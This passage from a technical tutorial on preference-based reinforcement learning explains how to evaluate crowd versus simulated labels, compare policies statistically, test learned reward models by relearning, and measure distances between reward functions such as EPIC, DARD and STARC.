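- The agent doesn't manage to maximise the learned reward.
- The labellers make mistakes.
- The labellers want something other than a high game score.

Running the same system with simulated labels tests the reward model and the learning algorithm. If that agent plays well, both are probably sound. Adding random mistakes to the simulated labels then shows roughly how much harm careless answers would do, and any remaining gap suggests a difference in goals. Both explanations applied on Montezuma's Revenge, since the labellers penalised deaths and the game was very sensitive to wrong labels. The test for mistakes is the weakest part of this procedure because people's mistakes aren't random.

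People and simulated teachers can also disagree about details without affecting the result. On Q*bert, where the player earns points by covering tiles, the reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a 25-step clip, but its total reward over 1,000 steps still followed the game score closely.

#### Labels from a crowd

Yuan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They hired about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning, and gave them a task description, criteria for judging and five examples they had analysed. They also mixed in pairs that experts had already labelled, and discarded the work of annotators who got too many of these wrong.

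They tested these measures on a driving task in which a car turns left across a junction. Written instructions alone gave the lowest accuracy. Adding the examples raised it, and adding the filter brought agreement with the experts to 98%. The researchers served as the experts, so the 98% shows that the crowd had learned to apply the researchers' standard.

They then used the labels to train reward models, and trained policies on stored experience with these rewards. The first three rows use the scale on which an expert scores 100, and the last shows the percentage of successful trips:

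| | True or hand-written reward | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Ant in a maze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving | 70% | 63% | 71% |

On the robotics tasks, crowd labels were nearly as good as simulated ones. These scores are averages of three runs with one learning algorithm, implicit Q-learning. With a different algorithm, TD3+BC, switching from simulated to crowd labels lowered the walking and running score from 75 to 52. But when the reward model was a transformer, the same switch raised the score from 63 to 72. Showing that one source of labels is better therefore requires testing more than one combination of reward model and learning algorithm.

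On all five Atari games tested, with 2,000 comparisons each, agents trained on crowd labels scored higher than those trained on simulated labels. The gap was clearly larger than the spread between runs only on Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with simulated labels. In 2018, human labels had done worse on that game. The results may differ because the 2018 agent could try new ways to please labellers who liked to see it hit the ball, while an agent that learns from stored games mostly stays close to the recorded play.

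The driving result is the most interesting because success was measured separately from the reward. The hand-written reward had gone through several revisions and combined eight terms, such as penalties for collisions and lane changes. On the left turn, policies trained on it succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 70% for policies trained on crowd labels. In one example, the car trained on crowd labels stopped behind a waiting vehicle, while the car trained on the hand-written reward drove into it. If Yuan and colleagues had measured only return under the hand-written reward, they could have missed this improvement.

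The walking, maze and robot-hand results are hard to interpret because they use D4RL, a collection of stored experience. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* mostly avoids D4RL because of a "survival instinct" in offline learning, meaning that an algorithm that stays close to good recorded behaviour can do well even when its rewards are wrong. Similar scores for crowd and simulated labels may therefore show only that the labels made little difference. Training the same algorithm on random rewards would test this. If the score hardly drops, the task is unsuitable for comparing labels.

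### Judging an agent without a known reward

Christiano and colleagues had only video to show that the Hopper robot had learned to do backflips. Video can prove this, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the policy after 900 comparisons is better than the policy after 600.

#### Counting successes

If a task has a clear end point, such as an open drawer, evaluators can count how often each policy reaches it. Results from only a few attempts are easy to overinterpret. If the old policy succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts and the new one in 14 of 20, the difference is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is about 15 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 100 attempts each and the same success rates, the standard error would fall to about 7 points.

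Starting both policies from the same 20 positions gives a fairer test. Suppose the new policy succeeds from five positions where the old one failed, and fails from one where the old one succeeded. The other 14 positions don't help distinguish the policies. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new policy would happen by chance 11% of the time. This result is encouraging but not enough to justify another expensive round.

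Success counts also don't measure how the robot succeeded. A policy that opens the drawer by slamming into it is still counted as a success. It helps to record the time taken, the force used and any operator intervention.

#### Asking people which policy is better

People can compare the policies directly on style, comfort and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Each judge watches two episodes from the same start state, one from each policy. The episodes are shown whole because a policy can look good in two-second clips and still never finish the task. Judges aren't told which policy is which, and a program randomly chooses which episode goes on the left, because people who have spent days training a robot expect it to improve.

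With 100 judgements, the standard error of the new policy's share of wins is about 5 percentage points. A share of 60% is therefore two standard errors above an even split. Detecting a share of 55% with the same confidence takes about 400 judgements.

A single preference doesn't show which part of the behaviour changed. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a DeepMind project with agents in a simulated house, collected more detailed judgements. People marked the moments when an agent made progress on their instructions or did something wrong. The reward model learned to estimate progress, U, and the reward for each step was the change in that estimate:

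$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

When someone asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose as the agent picked up a yellow fruit and put it in place, and fell when it grabbed a red one. These changes occurred at the points people had marked. A robotics project could use such marks for evaluation. If they show that a new policy grasps better but drops objects more often, the next round of queries can focus on dropping.

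### Deciding whether to run another round

A better policy after a new round doesn't prove that the new labels helped. The agent also had more training, and perhaps a lucky seed. The following test separates these explanations:

1. Before collecting any labels, save the current policy, reward model and training data, and write down the stopping rule.
2. Make a list of about 50 varied start states and keep them out of training. Use the same list in every round.
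3. Continue training from the saved copy in three ways, for the same number of steps. The first version gets, say, 200 new labels on clips from the current policy. The second gets 200 new labels on older clips. The third gets no new labels.
4. Repeat each version with at least five seeds.
5. Run the resulting policies and the saved policy from the listed start states.
6. Have people who labelled none of the training data compare the episodes blind.
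7. Apply the stopping rule.

The start states have to be fixed, but they also have to differ from one another. A policy can memorise one starting position, so a high score from there is little evidence of how well it performs from others. According to *TREND*, the original results for RL-VLM-F came from an environment that always started in the same way, while TREND's own tests randomised the position of the arm and the goal.

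The second version in step 3 is the equal-label baseline. If it improves as much as the first, the project needed more labels but not necessarily new clips. If the version without new labels improves just as much, the agent only needed more training. Running all three versions may be too expensive on a real robot. In that case, the version without new labels is the baseline to keep, because the most urgent question is whether to pay for more labelling at all.

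Even five seeds can reveal a consistent effect. If the new labels made no difference, the first version would beat the third with all five seeds in only one of 32 experiments on average.

The judges have to be new, for the same reason that the people who rank a planner's calibration pairs have to be new. They also need better information than the labellers had, such as a second camera angle or a photograph of the object's final position.

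A simple stopping rule is to accept the new policy if it wins at least 60 of 100 comparisons with the saved one and succeeds at least as often, and to stop after two consecutive rounds without an accepted policy. If the two policies were equally good, the new one would win 60 or more comparisons about 3% of the time. A policy that people really prefer 65% of the time would pass nearly nine times in ten, but one they prefer 55% of the time would pass less than one time in five. The rule therefore often misses small improvements, which is reasonable if a round takes several days of work. These figures assume independent judgements, so the comparisons should be spread over the start states, the seeds and several judges.

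Evaluators should also compare the new policy with a much older one. Suppose policy 2 beats policy 1 in 60% of comparisons, and policy 3 beats policy 2 in 60%. Each win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so policy 3 should beat policy 1 with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If it wins only half of these comparisons, each round has probably improved one quality at the expense of another, and the team should decide which quality matters more before collecting more labels.

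## Testing the reward model on its own

A policy can behave well even if the final reward model is poor. Suppose a simulated cheetah learns to run while its reward model is still being trained. In the first rounds, people compare clips of it lying on its back with clips of it getting up, and the reward model learns to score getting up highly. Once the cheetah can run, nearly all new comparisons are between faster and slower running, and fitting the reward model to them may distort its scores for getting up. This doesn't harm the trained cheetah, which no longer falls over. But a new policy that starts on the floor and learns only from the final reward model may not learn to get up.

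The original policy's behaviour therefore depends on a sequence of reward models and on the experience it gathered under each. This could help explain why some of the Atari reward models that Ibarz and colleagues froze failed to train new agents.

The reward model's quality matters when a team wants to retrain after a hardware change, switch to a stronger learning algorithm, transfer the reward to a robot with a different body or use it in a planner. It also matters if the policy keeps learning after people have stopped labelling. A team that only uses the trained policy in the environment where it was trained can discard the reward model.

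### The relearning test

McKinney and colleagues examined this problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Their test has four steps:

1. Train a policy and a reward model together in the usual loop.
2. Freeze the reward model.
3. Train new policies on it from random starting weights, with the same algorithm and settings.
4. Compare the true returns of the original and new policies.

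The experiment used Half-Cheetah, where the true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for large actions. A simulated teacher answered 2,000 queries about 50-step clips, sampling each answer from the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy was trained with soft actor-critic, and its stored experience was relabelled each time the reward model was refitted.

The researchers varied only how long the policy trained between rounds. Every setting used 50 rounds of about 40 comparisons each. The policy trained for 20,000 steps per round when the total was 1 million steps, and for 160,000 per round at the largest total, 8 million. For each setting, the researchers ran the whole loop ten times and trained five new policies on each of the ten reward models.

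More training between rounds raised the original policy's true return but lowered the new policies' true return. A developer who watched only the original policy would have chosen the setting that produced the worst reward model. Each average covers 50 new policies, but groups of five share a reward model, so the evidence is closer to ten independent results than to 50.

#### Why more training hurt the reward model

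McKinney and colleagues suspect that the labelled clips included too little poor behaviour. In an example from the 8-million-step setting, most clips had high true rewards, while clips from a 1-million-step run were spread more evenly across the range of rewards.

Some rough arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the cheetah needs 500,000 steps to learn to run. At 20,000 steps per round, that takes 25 rounds, so about 1,000 comparisons show the cheetah before it can run. At 160,000 steps per round, it takes about three rounds, so only about 125 do. The reward model then has little information about how to get from flailing to running, which a new policy must learn first.

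This explanation is a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't test whether adding clips of poor behaviour would fix the reward model. Adding them would also conflict with the advice on choosing queries. Hu and colleagues found that asking about older clips made the current policy worse on locomotion tasks. A team that only wants a policy should therefore ask mostly about recent behaviour. If the team also wants a reusable reward, it should spend some labels on clips of poor and middling behaviour.

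#### Two rooms and an ensemble

A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with an inside room and an outside room, joined by a gap two cells wide. The agent earned reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the outside room had few labels.

With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The ensemble made little difference to the original policies, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown its benefit.

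The single networks sometimes gave very high scores to outside cells that the labels hardly covered. Suppose the inside room is worth 10 per step and one network gives an outside cell 20. A policy trained on that network will go to that cell. If the other four networks give the cell 0, the average is 4, and a policy trained on the average stays inside. Averaging would not have helped if all five networks had overrated the same cell.

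McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that it is unclear whether the same mechanism caused the Atari failures. Ensembles and shorter training between rounds may not help on larger problems. Even the main result did not hold in another small grid world, where longer training between rounds did not harm the new policies.

#### Interpreting the result

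A new policy can also fail because the learning algorithm got stuck. Comparing the learned returns of the new and original policies, as Tien and colleagues did, can show whether the reward model is at fault. But a low learned return for the new policy doesn't always rule out a fault in the reward model, because a reward that gives an untrained policy no guidance can also leave it stuck.

Without a true reward, a team can compare the policies by counting successes or by asking people to judge them blind. Five new policies are a sensible minimum, because a single failure might be bad luck. Passing the test means only that this algorithm, in this environment, did not find a damaging error in the reward model.

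### Held-out accuracy and plots

Held-out accuracy takes minutes to compute, and low accuracy is a good reason not to start a relearning test. High accuracy is weaker evidence because it covers only the behaviour in the test set, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. For example, the reward model used to train the spinning Reacher arm was 96.6% accurate.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is more informative when whole trajectories are held out, because two clips from the same run can be nearly identical. It also helps to report accuracy separately for each round and for close pairs, since easy pairs can hide a failure on the latest behaviour. Labelling errors limit the accuracy that can be measured. If labellers get 10% of answers wrong at random, even a perfect reward model will agree with only 90% of the held-out labels.

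When the true reward is available, researchers often plot it alongside the learned reward. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues plotted both over time for a sweeping task and a walking task, and the two matched reasonably well apart from their scale. But the episodes came from policies trained on those same learned rewards, so the plots don't show how the rewards would guide an untrained policy. Lee and colleagues list robustness to new dynamics and starting states among the properties they did not explore.

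A plot of predicted rewards can reveal a problem that matters for training. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, predicted rewards bunched in the middle of the range on two walker tasks, and on both tasks using those predictions gave substantially lower returns than using the true reward.

When no true reward is available, a team can plot the learned reward over recordings of a good attempt, a fall and a robot standing still, and check that it goes up and down at sensible moments. The team can also test which inputs the reward depends on. Michaud and colleagues blurred parts of Atari screens and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. It changed most when they blurred the ball in Breakout and the score display in Seaquest. The score display changes as soon as the player earns a point, so the Seaquest model could predict the reward without learning anything about the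 game.

Such maps suggest what a model may be doing, and hand-made inputs can test this. For example, the researchers deleted the goal from their grid world. Both methods also raise false alarms. The Seaquest reward became much noisier when the score display was removed, but a policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 712 when the display was present.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

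Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them. Doubling every reward produces large differences but leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The potential Φ might measure closeness to a goal, so that the agent gains reward for approaching and loses it for moving away. Over a long episode these terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state.

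Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed EPIC, the distance that Tien and colleagues used, to ignore both kinds of change. Its first step removes shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Capital S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently at random. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

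$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Suppose an agent can go to state A, B or C, and the reward depends only on where it arrives. The reward model has swapped B and C:

| | A | B | C | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Learned reward | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, −1, 0 |

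For rewards like these, the first step simply subtracts the average. If the sample covers the three states equally, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{(1)(1) + (0)(-1) + (-1)(0)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

and the distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5. A relearning test would find nothing wrong, because new policies would also go to A. But if someone later blocked the way to A, the agent would go to C, the worst state.

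The result depends on the sample. If the sample contained only A and C, both rewards would rank A higher, so the correlation would be 1 and the distance would be 0.

#### How well distances predict behaviour

Gleave and colleagues compared several learned rewards in a maze where a point has to get round a wall. Two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations while training a policy on it. The distances use a mixture of expert and random behaviour, and the true returns of new policies average nine runs:

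| Reward | Distance from true reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

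The adversarial rewards failed the relearning test badly, even though the policies trained alongside them performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward. The reward learned from simulated comparisons passed, even when the wall was moved.

The researchers designed Mirage to fool distance measures. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. When the sample contained only random behaviour, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.02, lower than the 0.07 for the reward learned from comparisons. With only expert behaviour, it was almost zero. The mixture exposed the error because it contained both journeys round the wall and random wandering.

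EPIC also comes with a guarantee, but a loose one. The true return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

$$\frac{16K}{1-\gamma} \times \text{typical size of the true reward} \times D$$

where K measures how poorly the sample covers the two best policies. With perfect coverage (K = 1), a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of about 1 per step, a distance of 0.06 guarantees a loss of no more than 96. An agent earning 1 per step has a discounted return of only 100, so the guarantee says almost nothing. Distances are more useful for ranking reward models than for certifying one.

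#### Later distances

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, which creates impossible transitions. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward isn't trained on such jumps, so its output for them is arbitrary. Their distance measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment to sample transitions, nearly all of which could occur. It predicted policy performance better than EPIC in a navigation task and a robot-arm task.

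STARC replaces each reward with the advantage it implies for a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, then rescales the two sets of advantages and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst possible loss of true return, up to constant factors. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

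Estimates of STARC distance are less reliable for robots. On Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, so the order was right but the absolute values meant little.

All of these measurements need a true reward, which a real project doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another instead. For example, a team could fit two reward models to labels from different people and measure the distance between them. A large distance would show that the models represent the task differently, but a small one could mean that both groups of labellers made the same mistake.

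### Tasks where a wrong reward works

A good policy is even weaker evidence for the reward model when the algorithm learns from stored experience. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in 17 standard data sets with zero, or with the data set's average reward. They measured the damage as

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\text{return with true reward} - \text{best uninformed return}}{\text{return with true reward} - \text{worst uninformed return}}$$

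The uninformed returns come from the two constant rewards and a random policy, and a negative degradation counts as zero. In a small maze, the true reward gave a return of 104.4, the constant rewards gave 56.5 and 55.0, and a random policy gave 49.5. The degradation was 47.9/54.9 = 87%, so the reward clearly mattered. On a medium-quality Half-Cheetah data set, the degradation was 2.5%. On a similar Hopper data set, the average reward did slightly better than the true one.

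Twelve of the 17 data sets fell below the 20% threshold that Shin and colleagues set for testing reward learning. With zero reward, their algorithm imitates the data. These results are averages of only three runs, but they cast doubt on many published comparisons of reward models.

Imitation can't explain every result, because agents trained on wrong rewards sometimes outperform the policies that produced their training data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, using zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper data sets, these agents hopped better than the policies that had produced the data, and occasionally better than agents trained on the true reward.

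They explain that offline algorithms usually avoid actions that could lead outside the data. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so an agent can stay within the data for long only if it keeps hopping. It therefore learns not to fall, whatever its reward.

The effect weakened when the data contained many different ways to stay upright. It disappeared on Half-Cheetah, where every recording lasts 1,000 steps and survival is unrelated to speed. Training with wrong rewards there mostly did no better than imitation.

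Tests of a learned reward on stored experience should therefore use constant and sign-reversed rewards as baselines, as well as random ones. Suppose training on the learned reward gives a return of 80, while the true reward gives 85 and a constant reward gives 78. The learned reward achieves 94% of the true reward's return, which looks excellent, but it has added only 2 of the 7 points that any reward information could add. Li and colleagues measure this problem by dividing the best possible return by the gap between it and the worst of the three wrong-reward returns. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong reward still gives 80, the result is 5. If the worst wrong reward gives 20, the result is 1.25, and the task is a much better test.

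A stronger test is whether the agent can learn behaviour that the data don't contain. Shin and colleagues used recordings of a point moving between random places in an open maze, none of which showed a complete lap. The agent learned from human comparisons of short segments to circle the maze anticlockwise, which it could hardly have done through imitation or caution alone.

In the ordinary loop, a walker can also learn to stay upright from a constant positive reward if falling ends the episode. A relearning test on such a task therefore needs a constant-reward run for comparison.

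### Which checks to run first

The table lists the checks roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most. A serious failure in an early check is a reason to fix the reward model before running the next one.

| Check | What it costs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Minutes, and some labels kept out of training | A model that has not learned from the labels | Errors on behaviour outside the labelled clips |
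| Plots and hand-made inputs | A few hours of someone's attention | Rewards at the wrong moments, and reliance on irrelevant inputs | Exploits nobody thought to try |
| Distance between rewards | Seconds to hours of computing, and a true reward or a second model | Wrong rankings that the current policy never reveals | Errors outside the sample, or shared by both models |
| Constant, random and reversed rewards | At least three training runs | Tasks where good behaviour says little about the reward | Whether the learned reward is right |
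| Relearning test | At least five training runs, plus evaluation | Errors that a new policy exploits, and missing guidance for beginners | Errors that appear only with another algorithm, body or environment |

Teams that will keep only the policy can skip the relearning test and evaluate the policy instead. If the reward will be used to train a different robot, the test should use that robot, in simulation if possible, because success with the original robot doesn't show that the reward will work for the new one.
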